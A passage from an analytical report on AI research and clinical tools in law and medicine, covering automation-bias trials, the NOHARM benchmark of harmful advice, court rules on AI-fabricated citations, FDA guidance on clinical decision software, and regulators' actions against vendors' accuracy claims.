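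Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a later trial that four Minnesota professors ran with about 100 students. Students who used AI to pull together legal sources did that task 50% to 70% better than the others, and they kept an advantage in the next task, which everyone did without AI. In the last stage, all the students used AI to revise their own memos. Weak drafts often improved, but some students with the strongest drafts accepted changes that made their memos worse.

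Neither trial included practicing lawyers. *From Process to Evidence* surveys research on hallucinations in general-purpose models, errors in commercial tools, law professors' preferences between human and AI answers, and automated citation checking. None of that research measures how often lawyers notice a tool's errors.

### Physicians given wrong advice

Medical researchers have studied automation bias more directly by planting errors in the advice that physicians receive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial run in Pakistan from June 20 to August 15, 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources.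 Half the physicians saw the model's real recommendations, and the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that physicians offered unaltered advice from a model scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those offered advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the model.

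These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the flawed group's six cases contained no planted error. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the loss on the other three averaged 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes an experiment with 223 health professionals. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

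Experience gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly, with a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
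|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

None of these experiments tested a grounded tool. A physician using OpenEvidence can open the cited paper, which should make errors easier to catch, but reading a paper takes more effort than looking again at an image already on the screen, which is all the radiologists had to do. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a machine more often when its output is harder to check, and showing them the reasons for a recommendation sometimes increases their trust in a wrong one. A citation could also increase trust in a wrong answer.

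The planted errors were also far more common than errors are likely to be in ordinary use. This could make the results look too bad, or it could make them look too good, because physicians who rarely see errors have less reason to expect one.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that found no sign of physicians copying from PreA, a chatbot that supported specialist consultations. Software could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from the notes of those who did not, and the two groups did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests ordered or treatment. This is evidence that PreA did not change physicians' decisions. It is weaker evidence about whether they would have caught a bad error, because the researchers planted none, and a physician who copied a correct assessment might have written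 much the same note unaided.

One registered trial, PRECISE (NCT07037940), compares OpenEvidence, a leading grounded tool, with GPT-4. The registry entry, Montefiore's *Physician Response Evaluation With Contextual Insights vs. Standard Engines*, lists it as enrolling. Internal medicine physicians, including residents, work through de-identified patient cases in a single session of about 90 minutes, according to iatroX's *OpenEvidence's PRECISE Trial*, which said that the results were still being processed. No results seem to have appeared since, and GPT-4 will be badly outdated by the time they do. The trial will show how often physicians catch errors only if the researchers recorded the answers each tool gave them.

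### How often people open the sources

In a survey reported in Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 77% of clinicians said they verify AI output, largely by consulting databases such as UpToDate and PubMed or by clicking on citations. Yet 73% were at least somewhat confident they could tell whether an answer was valid without consulting any outside source. Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate, so it benefits if clinicians believe AI answers need checking against a trusted reference.

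Records of actual behavior come from the general public, and they show much less checking. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that only 1% of visits to a results page with an AI Overview led to a click on a source cited in the overview. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) describes a user study of general-purpose chatbots in which participants clicked on references most often in ChatGPT, at a rate of about 12%. Participants were mostly satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

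These rates probably understate how often professionals open sources, because a physician choosing a dose has more reason to check than someone looking up a recipe. The survey and the click data also measure different things. A clinician who opens one source a week can truthfully say that they verify AI output, even if they don't check most of the answers they read.

Companies that sell grounded tools could presumably measure from their own logs how often users open the cited links, but none seems to have published this figure. Opening a link does not prove that the user read the source carefully, but if nobody opened the links, the answer can only have been checked against what the user already knew or looked up elsewhere.

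*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported verifying more often. Finding a fabrication may have made them more careful, but careful students may also find more fabrications. If people learn to check by finding fabrications, very few users of tools that almost never fabricate a citation will learn this way, even if those tools often get real sources wrong.

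### How long a check takes

Clio argues in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* that linked citations let lawyers review the authority behind an answer "often in seconds per claim". A few seconds may be enough to see that a case exists, but Clio also tells lawyers to verify each authority in full and to look for contrary authority and omissions. Nobody seems to have timed lawyers doing all of this. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, a GPT-5 agent took an average of 15.3 steps to check one excerpt from a brief, though this is only a loose comparison with a lawyer's work.

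Physicians cannot check every reference in every answer because there are too many. Lotan and colleagues collected 4,979 citations from OpenEvidence's answers to 150 prompts, or about 33 per answer. At one minute per citation, checking a single answer would take over half an hour. A sensible physician would check only the one or two statements on which the treatment depends. This works well for checking a dose, but less well when the error is in a statement that looked too ordinary to check.

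A better display might make checking faster. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype for lawyers who use AI to summarize depositions, the transcripts of sworn testimony taken before trial, which often run to hundreds of pages. A language model lists the facts in the transcript, with page and line numbers, and compares the list with the summary. The screen shows which facts are missing from the summary and which citations do not fully support their statements. In one example, the summary mentions a $10 million life insurance policy. The transcript confirms the amount but does not say that the policy was for life insurance.

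The prototype can also place two summaries side by side and highlight facts that appear in only one, or in neither. This helps because a lawyer can't find a missing fact by following the summary's own citations. However, the list of facts also comes from a language model, so a fact the model overlooked may be missing from both the list and the summary.

Farzi and colleagues set up the prototype with nine public transcripts but report no trial with users, so there is no evidence yet that it helps lawyers catch more errors or work faster. They cite an earlier study in which highlighting the source text reduced legal experts' editing time and increased their trust. These effects are benefits only if the summaries were accurate enough to justify them.

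### What NOHARM found about harmful advice

*NOHARM* measures how much harm could follow if a physician simply did what an AI tool recommended. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *First, do NOHARM*, released in December 2025, and the results here come from the July 2026 version. They chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, from real written questions that primary care physicians at Stanford had sent to specialists in 2023 and 2024, and changed details to protect patients. They also wrote ten variants of each case, with differences that should not affect the advice.

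For each case, the researchers listed actions a physician might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 to 9.

| Rating | Meaning | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| 7–9 | Appropriate | Leaving it out (omission) |
| 4–6 | Uncertain | Neither |
| 1–3 | Inappropriate | Recommending it (commission) |

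Ratings further from the middle meant more serious potential harm, and an error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Software then compared each tool's advice with the ratings. Agreement between the software and physicians (kappa 0.80) was about the same as agreement among physicians (0.78).

One patient with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 gave the stronger of two sample answers, which was to hold the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the weaker one, which was to go ahead with a slower infusion, preventive drugs and close monitoring. The weaker plan sounds careful, and a generalist who did not know the guidance on such reactions might well accept it.

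The main analysis covered 20 language models and four widely used retrieval-based clinical tools, tested through their APIs in May and June 2026. The share of cases with at least one potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates, with no significant differences among them, and their advice also changed less across the variants. This is good evidence for grounded clinical tools, although it does not show whether retrieval, the underlying model or the vendor's instructions caused the better results. Asking for complete advice improved the performance of general-purpose models but worsened that of the clinical tools, presumably because vendors had already tuned the clinical tools for such questions.

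More than 80% of the severe errors across all the systems were omissions, which weakens the argument that users can correct a tool by opening its citations. A physician can check a wrong dose against the linked paper, but when the tool leaves out a necessary test, there is no sentence or link to check. The physician would have to already know the test was needed, and may have consulted the tool because they didn't. The share of omissions was higher among weaker systems, so it may be below 80% for the clinical tools.

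Wu and colleagues do not claim that up to a quarter of real patients would suffer severe harm. Their grading software often counted an action as omitted if the advice only implied it. Many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a physician might arrange without being told. The cases were also puzzling enough that someone had asked a specialist. Doing nothing would have carried potential for severe harm in 37% of them, more than following the advice of any tested model.

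The researchers did not check the tools' citations. They also tested a smaller set of cases by entering the questions by hand, and this produced lower scores than the API wherever they could compare the two. That gives some support to the concern that the NYU study put OpenEvidence at a disadvantage by using a browser, but most of the manual tests were run before the API tests, and the products may have changed in between.

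### Physicians who ignore good advice

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study of 101 generalist physicians, each of whom wrote management plans for six of the cases. For two cases they could use the internet and reference works but no AI, for two they had GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. Their plans were better when AI was available, but still scored below those the leading models produced alone.

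Only 72 of the physicians messaged the GPT-5.4 assistant, and they sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. They often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added all of its recommendations, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or the assistant. Some of the omitted advice may have seemed too obvious to write down, and the scoring rewarded complete plans.

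An earlier trial supports the same conclusion. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning in that trial, although the model did well alone.

Physicians accepted bad advice in some experiments and did not use good advice in others. A busy reader can easily do both by skimming an answer and taking only what seems plausible. Telling physicians to be more skeptical would not be enough, because they might also reject more good advice. They need to distinguish good advice from bad, and *NOHARM* did not measure how well they did that when the assistant was wrong.

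### From bad advice to an injured patient

None of these results shows that a grounded clinical tool has injured anyone. Pharmacists at the University of Wisconsin were testing OpenEvidence when it gave a dangerously high dose in an answer. Gilles Frydman, who founded one of the earliest online patient communities, told Spichak that the NYU benchmark study does not "even relate to real care". The same is true of most research on these tools, which examines only the answer or a written plan.

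It is still unclear whether such an injury has already occurred. Evidence would most likely be in hospitals' incident reports, malpractice claims or the files of patient safety organizations such as ECRI, an American nonprofit. Only a systematic search of those records could support a claim that none has occurred, and even that search would cover only injuries that someone had connected to a tool.

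Errors by older software have led to unnecessary treatment. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of electrocardiograms that computers had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners they did not need. Researchers could trace these errors because both the electrocardiogram and the computer's reading survived for a specialist to review.

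Injuries from a chatbot's answers would be much harder to spot, even if they were fairly numerous. OpenEvidence counted 30 million questions from physicians in May 2026, according to a *New York Times* article quoted by Currier (2026). If one answer in 100,000 contributed to an injury (an invented rate), there would be 300 injuries a month. But with roughly 700,000 clinicians using the tool each month, the average user would encounter one about every 200 years, so almost none of them would have seen the tool hurt anyone.

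### Why errors surface in court more often than in the clinic

The opponent and the judge both have reason to look for mistakes in a lawyer's brief, because the opponent wants to win and the judge has to decide whether the cited cases support the argument. Both can open the same sources as the lawyer, and they can still check the brief a year later because its text doesn't change. In *Farris*, the judges needed only the brief and its sources to find the false quotations.

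Much legal work never gets this scrutiny. A client who receives a memo or a draft contract usually can't judge the law in it, and an error may stay hidden unless a dispute arises. Private legal advice is closer to medicine than to litigation in this respect.

| | Court filing | Private legal advice | Answer from a clinical tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who else usually reads it | Opponent and judge | Client, sometimes another lawyer | Nobody |
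| Can they check the sources? | Yes | Sometimes | No, because they never see the answer |
| What may expose an error | Comparing the text with its sources | A later dispute | An unexpected outcome for the patient |
| Is there a public record? | Usually | Rarely | Rarely |

Opposing lawyers do not reliably catch errors either. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) discusses *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which one side's filings contained fabricated citations. The opposing lawyers did not alert the California appeals court and apparently learned of the problem only after the court raised it. The court declined to order sanctions payable to the opposing lawyers.

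In medicine, colleagues check some of what a physician does with an AI tool's answer. A pharmacist may question an unusual dose, and a nurse may notice an allergy. But they see the prescription, not the answer or its citations, and they are better placed to stop a wrong drug than to notice that nobody ordered a necessary test. Colleagues are therefore least likely to catch errors of omission, which make up most of the severe harm in *NOHARM*.

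A patient's outcome is a poor substitute for having a second person check an AI tool's answer, because sick people often get worse despite good care and many recover despite a mistake. If a patient does badly, the chart will show which drug the physician prescribed, but it may not show whether the physician consulted an AI tool or what the tool recommended. Hospitals could save each answer with the chart, along with the date and the product version, so that reviewers could compare the answer with its sources after a bad outcome.

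## Whether rules should bind the professional or the vendor

Court rules on AI errors bind the person who signs a filing, and none seems to bind the vendor whose tool produced the error. American medical law binds the vendor first, because software that recommends a treatment can count as a medical device unless it qualifies for an exemption. But one condition of the exemption is that clinicians can check the basis of each recommendation, so a vendor that shows its sources may avoid device regulation and leave the checking to the user. Regulators have held vendors to account more directly by challenging the accuracy figures in their advertising.

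### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to anyone who signs a paper filed in a federal civil case. The signer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. A judge who finds a violation may sanction the lawyer, the law firm or the party. The rule does not apply to a software company, because the company does not sign the filing.

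*Farris* was a criminal appeal, so Rule 11 did not apply. The Sixth Circuit relied instead on ethical duties, including the duty to supervise. The lawyer had breached that duty by leaving an unnamed staff member to oversee the AI draft. None of the court's orders concerned Thomson Reuters, whose product had generated the false quotations.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies existing ethics rules to generative AI. It is advisory, but courts cite it, as the Sixth Circuit did in *Farris*. The opinion lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task. A lawyer may need to check less when using a tool designed for legal work, especially one the lawyer has already used with good results. But for anything submitted to a court, the lawyer must review the output, correct misstatements and add any controlling authority the tool left out.

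The allowance for familiar legal tools would not have helped the lawyer in *Farris*, who told the court he had never used CoCounsel this way for an appeal brief. Lawyers who do have good experience with a tool are also judging it only by the errors they noticed.

Some judges have gone further by issuing standing orders, which set rules for their own courtrooms. In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that generative AI had not drafted a filing or that a person had checked the AI's text against print reporters or traditional legal databases. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Chicago told lawyers to name any AI tool they used and explain how they used it. The Fifth Circuit proposed a certificate for all its cases but dropped the proposal in 2024.

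The Florida Supreme Court's *In re* (2026), an order of May 28, bans such local requirements in the state's courts. It accompanied a change to the state's rule on signatures. Anyone who signs a filing now represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The change took effect on June 15 and covers both lawyers and people representing themselves. Penalties range from a reprimand to contempt or dismissal of the case.

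The new clause on citations is stricter than another part of the same rule, under which a signer vouches for the grounds of a document only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief". The citation clause has no such qualification, so a lawyer who trusted a tool in good faith has still made a false representation if the case does not exist, although a judge may choose not to punish it. The words "accurately cited" are less clear. They probably cover a false quotation like those in *Farris*, but a court might not apply them to a real case cited for something it did not decide.

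The Florida Supreme Court called the local orders reasonable but wanted to end the patchwork of obligations. Judges also learn little from a statement that a lawyer used AI, now that the main research products all include it. But the ban makes it harder to learn which tools fail. In about four out of five American cases involving lawyers, the public record does not identify the tool, and an order like Fuentes's would have supplied its name. Florida judges can presumably still ask about the tool once they have found an error.

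### England after *Ayinde*

In June 2025 the High Court in London heard two cases together. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing dispute. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on research done by his client. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check it against authoritative sources, such as the databases of reputable legal publishers. It referred the lawyers to their regulators.

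The judges also placed some of the duty on heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms, saying that guidance alone was not enough and that these leaders must take practical steps to make lawyers comply. The judges dealt mainly with freely available tools such as ChatGPT, so they did not say how far a lawyer may trust a grounded product from a publisher whose databases the court recommends.

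The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, consulted on new rules in early 2026. It proposed no general duty to declare AI use where a named lawyer takes responsibility for a document, but for some trial witness statements it proposed a declaration that AI had not generated the evidence. Like the Florida rule, these proposals place no duties on the tool's vendor.

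### Whether any rule reaches the maker of a legal tool

Bar authorities discipline lawyers, and courts sanction lawyers and parties. False advertising laws apply to legal publishers, as to other businesses, but they govern what a company promises, not how often its product is wrong.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating the tools themselves. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it to help judges research and interpret the law, which brings duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. It does not class research tools for law firms as high-risk. A vendor could therefore have extra duties when it sells a product to a court but not when it sells the same product to lawyers. This distinction makes some sense, since an opponent or a judge can correct a lawyer's mistake, while a judge's mistake binds the parties unless they appeal.

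Legal publishers also control what enters their databases, and no lawyer can check that for them. When Judge Castel sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata*, he attached one of the invented opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his order. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), both Westlaw and Lexis at first took in the full text of the fake case and added links to its citations, which led to other fake cases. The publishers replaced the text with an image within days, after a law librarian emailed his contacts about it. If they had left the text in place, a search tool could have retrieved the invented opinion from a trusted collection.

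Lexis and Westlaw now put warnings on decisions that discuss invented citations. By June 5, 2026, UNC Law Library had counted 889 such decisions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw. The totals may differ because of different criteria or delays. Both services have also occasionally linked an invented citation to a real case with the same volume and page number. The publishers have commercial reasons to fix such problems, but no court rule requires them to do so or to report how many they find.

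### When clinical software counts as a device

In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, explains how it reads the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance dated January 29, 2026. To be exempt, software must meet all four of the exemption's conditions.

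| Condition | A tool that answers typed questions from medical papers | An example the FDA says fails |
|---|---|---|
| It does not process medical images, signals or patterns | Passes if it works only from text and single test results | Software that reads hourly oxygen and heart-rate measurements to detect a patient getting worse |
| It displays or analyzes medical information | Passes, since studies and guidelines qualify | Software that recommends drugs from a file of a patient's genetic variants |
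| It supports a health professional with recommendations | Passes if only professionals use it and it does not direct their decisions | An insulin calculator for patients |
| It lets the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation | Depends on what the tool shows | A ranked list of depression treatments that withholds the full studies |

The conditions apply to each function, so adding a feature can change a product's status. A tool connected to health records, such as OpenEvidence's enterprise edition, would probably still pass the first condition if it summarized a patient's allergies and diagnoses. If it began interpreting readings from a continuous glucose monitor, it would fail that condition, because the FDA treats repeated readings as a pattern.

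The FDA also distinguishes between supporting a professional's judgment and directing it. Software that gives a prioritized list of treatments can fall outside device requirements, but software that gives a single specific directive does not. The agency's 2022 guidance was stricter about single recommendations, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that it drew criticism. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

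This matters for grounded tools because many clinical questions have one right answer, such as the maximum dose of a drug. But the FDA's decision not to enforce the law is weaker protection than a statutory exemption, because the agency can reverse it without Congress. The policy is also hard to apply when a tool wrongly presents one drug as the only suitable option, because the answer looks just like one the FDA would tolerate, and only someone who knows the medicine can tell them apart.

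### What counts as a basis a clinician can review

A working link may not be enough. One FDA example is software that ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. It passes because it identifies the full study reports, explains how it chose them, summarizes the strength of each, and points out which best match the patient. The depression software in the table does a similar job but fails because clinicians cannot get the full studies or tell which are closest to their patient. It also leaves out the warnings on the drugs' labels.

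By that reasoning, a citation to a paywalled paper may be inadequate for a physician who can open only the abstract. OpenEvidence's agreements with leading journals may help, but only if users can read the full text that the software searches. OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade feature resembles the summary of study strength in the cancer example. Access is less of a problem for UpToDate Expert AI, because its sources are articles its subscribers can already read.

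The FDA also recommends that vendors describe in plain language how they developed the software and how it performed in validation studies. If clinical vendors followed this fully, users would get much of the information auditors have asked for. But the guidance is not binding, and vendors may satisfy the condition in other ways. A vendor that decides its product is exempt does not need the FDA's approval before selling it. The FDA does not appear to have said publicly whether it regards OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI as a device.

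None of the examples in the guidance describes a language model that writes an answer from papers it has retrieved. The citations in such an answer may not be the basis of what the model wrote. Kim and colleagues found signs that GPT-4o often wrote from its training and then cited whichever passage seemed closest. A physician can still use such a citation to test whether the statement is true, but if the paper does not support the statement, the physician learns only that the tool's stated basis is wrong.

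The condition also concerns what the software's maker intends to make possible, so a vendor can meet it even if few users open a source. The FDA does take some account of how people behave, and the law firm Cooley named its reading of the changes, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), after this concern. The FDA warns that automation bias can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss something because no system prompted them, and that urgency makes both worse. It therefore says that software for urgent decisions fails the condition, because the clinician will not have time to review the basis. It also recommends putting the most important information first to avoid overload, which is hard to reconcile with the average of about 33 references per answer that OpenEvidence gave in Lotan's audit.

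The condition also covers only the recommendations a tool makes, so it does little about omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in *NOHARM*.

### What the FDA has done since January

The January 29 guidance replaced a version issued on January 6. In the earlier version, the FDA had mostly moved its consideration of urgency from whether software supports a professional's judgment to whether the professional can review the basis for the software's recommendations. The National Law Review noted that some of the old language remained, possibly by mistake, and the FDA deleted a leftover reference in the January 29 version.

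Around the same time, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on clinically evaluating device software, according to BioWorld's *Regulatory, Medical technology* (2026). The January 29 document still lists that guidance among the agency's existing policies.

The agency has kept some restrictions. It rejected a petition from the company Harrison.ai to deregulate some AI devices, according to the April issue of Arnold & Porter's *Virtual & Digital Health Digest* (2026). RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that, at a Boston conference in October, American and British regulators described their efforts to develop rules better suited to generative AI. No new American exemption or requirement specifically for grounded clinical tools seems to have followed.

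### Why OpenEvidence left Europe and Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the American exemption for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. A digital textbook is not a device, but software that informs the treatment of an individual patient usually is, and most such software needs assessment by an independent body. In the *Snitem* case of 2017, the EU's top court held that a program is a device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses. When OpenEvidence answers a question about the right dose for a 70-year-old with failing kidneys, it is arguably closer to that program than to a textbook.

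OpenEvidence withdrew from the EU and the UK in late April 2026. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* traces the news to a report of April 28. In a notice reproduced on a Spanish-language page titled *OpenEvidence*, the company blamed "mounting regulatory uncertainty" over AI systems and named the EU AI Act "among other rules". The notice did not mention device law or any problem with the product's answers.

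The AI Act does not fully explain the company's departure. Its high-risk duties for AI in medical devices were not due to apply until August 2027, while the device regulation had applied since 2021. The phrase "among other rules" could include device law, and the company may have preferred to leave before either law forced a decision. The AI Act does not apply in Britain, although Telehealth and Telecare Aware considers British regulatory guidance to date similar to it.

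Within weeks, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to defer key obligations under the Act and clarify how it overlaps with laws on particular products, according to Arnold & Porter's June digest. Apparently this did not bring OpenEvidence back. *OpenEvidence outside the US* (2026), published by its competitor iatroX, found on November 4 that OpenEvidence's terms still excluded some countries. Meanwhile, OpenEvidence announced partnerships with Anthropic and Penn Medicine to reach physicians in Africa and Asia (Landi, 2026, *OpenEvidence partners with Anthropic, Penn Medicine to expand physician access to AI*).

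Companies with European approval may find it easier to enter the British market. On October 21, 2026, the government announced a plan to accept devices with the EU's CE mark indefinitely, without an extra British review before sale. EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the plan still needs legislation. Ross Law's *UK government confirms indefinite EU CE mark recognition* (2026) says the plan would shelve an earlier proposal to make these devices obtain a separate British mark by 2030. The change would help OpenEvidence only if it seeks a CE mark or decides that it does not need one.

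More of the burden may also fall on vendors after a product is on sale. Hugh Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that the UK, the EU and the US all moved some oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use during 2026. This shift suits products that change every few months, because testing one version provides little evidence about the next. But oversight after approval also depends on regulators having the money to review what vendors send them.

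### What vendors' contracts say

In its terms of use dated May 6, 2025, OpenEvidence (2025) puts nearly all the risk on the clinician:

- The user is "solely responsible" for evaluating the information and for how they use it in treatment.
- The company gives no warranty that the content is accurate or complete.
- Its total liability is limited to $100.
- The user must bring any claim within a year.
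- The user must cover the company's losses and legal fees from claims that result from their use of the service.

The company also says it does not intend the service to recommend a particular therapy, yet about a third of the questions physicians ask it concern treatment. The statement may have a regulatory purpose as well as a contractual one, because a product's status under device law depends partly on what its maker intends it to do.

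An injured patient has not accepted these terms, so the $100 limit would not normally apply to them. But if the patient sued OpenEvidence, the company could ask the physician to cover its legal costs and any damages. The limits apply only as far as the law permits, and a court might refuse to enforce some of them. Hospitals that buy the enterprise edition may have negotiated better terms.

Thomson Reuters' *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* ranks six kinds of document that may apply, with the company's AI usage policy first, outside suppliers' terms second, and the company's general terms and conditions last. A law firm that wants to know who bears the loss from a false answer may have to read all six.

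Even if no contract barred the claim, an injured person would need a legal theory that treats a wrong answer like a faulty product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had identified with a guidebook. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product and the publisher had no duty to investigate them. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use them as technical tools.

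A clinical tool is like a guidebook in that it gives the reader text to evaluate. It is also like a chart, because it gives a specific answer that the user may act on within minutes, and the vendor's software generates that answer. No court seems to have decided which comparison fits.

### Action against accuracy claims

Regulators can act against a false advertisement without settling whether an answer is a product. The best-known medical case involved Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose product drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions from their electronic records and does not search medical literature. According to the Texas Attorney General, at least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time.

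Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces had advertised error rates of under 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and under 1 in 100,000 for "severe" ones. These are the same number, so the two claims differ only in what "critical" and "severe" mean. Ken Paxton, the attorney general, found the figures "likely inaccurate" and announced a settlement on September 18, 2024. The settlement requires Pieces to explain clearly what its measures mean or have an independent auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

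According to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), the Texas consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces paid none. The agreement lasts five years, and the state can end it after one. The company told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, but no court tested the figures.

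Proving a claim of fewer than 1 severe error in 100,000 summaries takes a lot of work. By the usual statistical rule, a company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had produced more than enough, over 5.4 million by its own count. But at five minutes each, comparing 300,000 summaries with patients' records would take a clinician 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Any company that advertises such a rate should have to explain who checked the summaries.

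The main legal case concerned DoNotPay, a consumer subscription service that advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". It generated legal documents and advice for people who mostly had no lawyer to check them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, charged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its quality. The FTC (2025) announced a final order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and have evidence before claiming again that it performs like a real lawyer. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

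The FTC brought another accuracy case in April 2025, against Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text. The company advertised 98% accuracy, but independent testing found 53% on general text. No regulator appears to have brought such a case against any of the main grounded legal or clinical products.

Some of the vendors' early advertising, such as LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" promise, might have been open to challenge. A regulator could have asked for evidence supporting these claims without first deciding how accurate a research tool must be.

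Policing vendors' claims can reward vague promises, such as LexisNexis's current one of "trustworthy" citations, because a vendor can avoid publishing a false error rate by publishing none. Policing will make advertising more honest, but getting vendors to publish error rates will require another rule.

### Dividing the duty

The case for binding the professional begins with what they know about the client or patient. A lawyer knows which court will hear the case, and a physician knows that the patient is pregnant, while the vendor may know neither. The professional also sees each answer before it can do harm. A single duty on the professional covers every tool and update, and gives them a reason to keep reading the sources.

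Critics of vendors can reply that requiring professionals to check a tool's output does not make them able to do it. In the Pakistani trial, physicians did worse with flawed advice even after 20 hours of AI training. Lawyers can't focus their checks on a tool's weak points if the vendor has not disclosed them. Each user also has to find the same error separately. If a tool gives 1,000 physicians the same wrong dose and each has an 80% chance of catching it, about 200 will miss it, whereas one correction by the vendor would prevent all of those mistakes.

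That is a good reason to bind the vendor, which has the logs, can test each version before release, and can correct an error for all users at once. The main objection is that strict duties may deprive professionals of a useful tool. Clinicians in 28 countries lost access to OpenEvidence, and some may have turned to general-purpose chatbots, whose makers do not sell them for clinical use. In *NOHARM*, the four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error, so switching could have made care worse. Users might also check a tool's answers less if they believed a regulator had already checked them.

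Rules can bind both the professional and the vendor. Professionals are well placed to catch an error that shows up when they open the source, such as a false quotation or a wrong dose, but not to know how often a tool leaves out a necessary test or misses a governing case. Only the vendor can measure that for each version across real questions. A sensible minimum would keep the professional's duty as it is and require vendors to publish dated error and omission rates. This would be much cheaper than device approval and would not stop anyone from selling a tool. Its benefit depends on whether professionals would act on the figures.

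A trial could test whether disclosing a grounded tool's error rates helps users catch its mistakes. Researchers would plant errors in the tool's answers and give half the lawyers or physicians its error rates for each kind of question. If that half caught many more errors without spending much more time, disclosure might be enough. If they caught no more than the other half, there would be a stronger case for making vendors meet a minimum standard of accuracy before sale.

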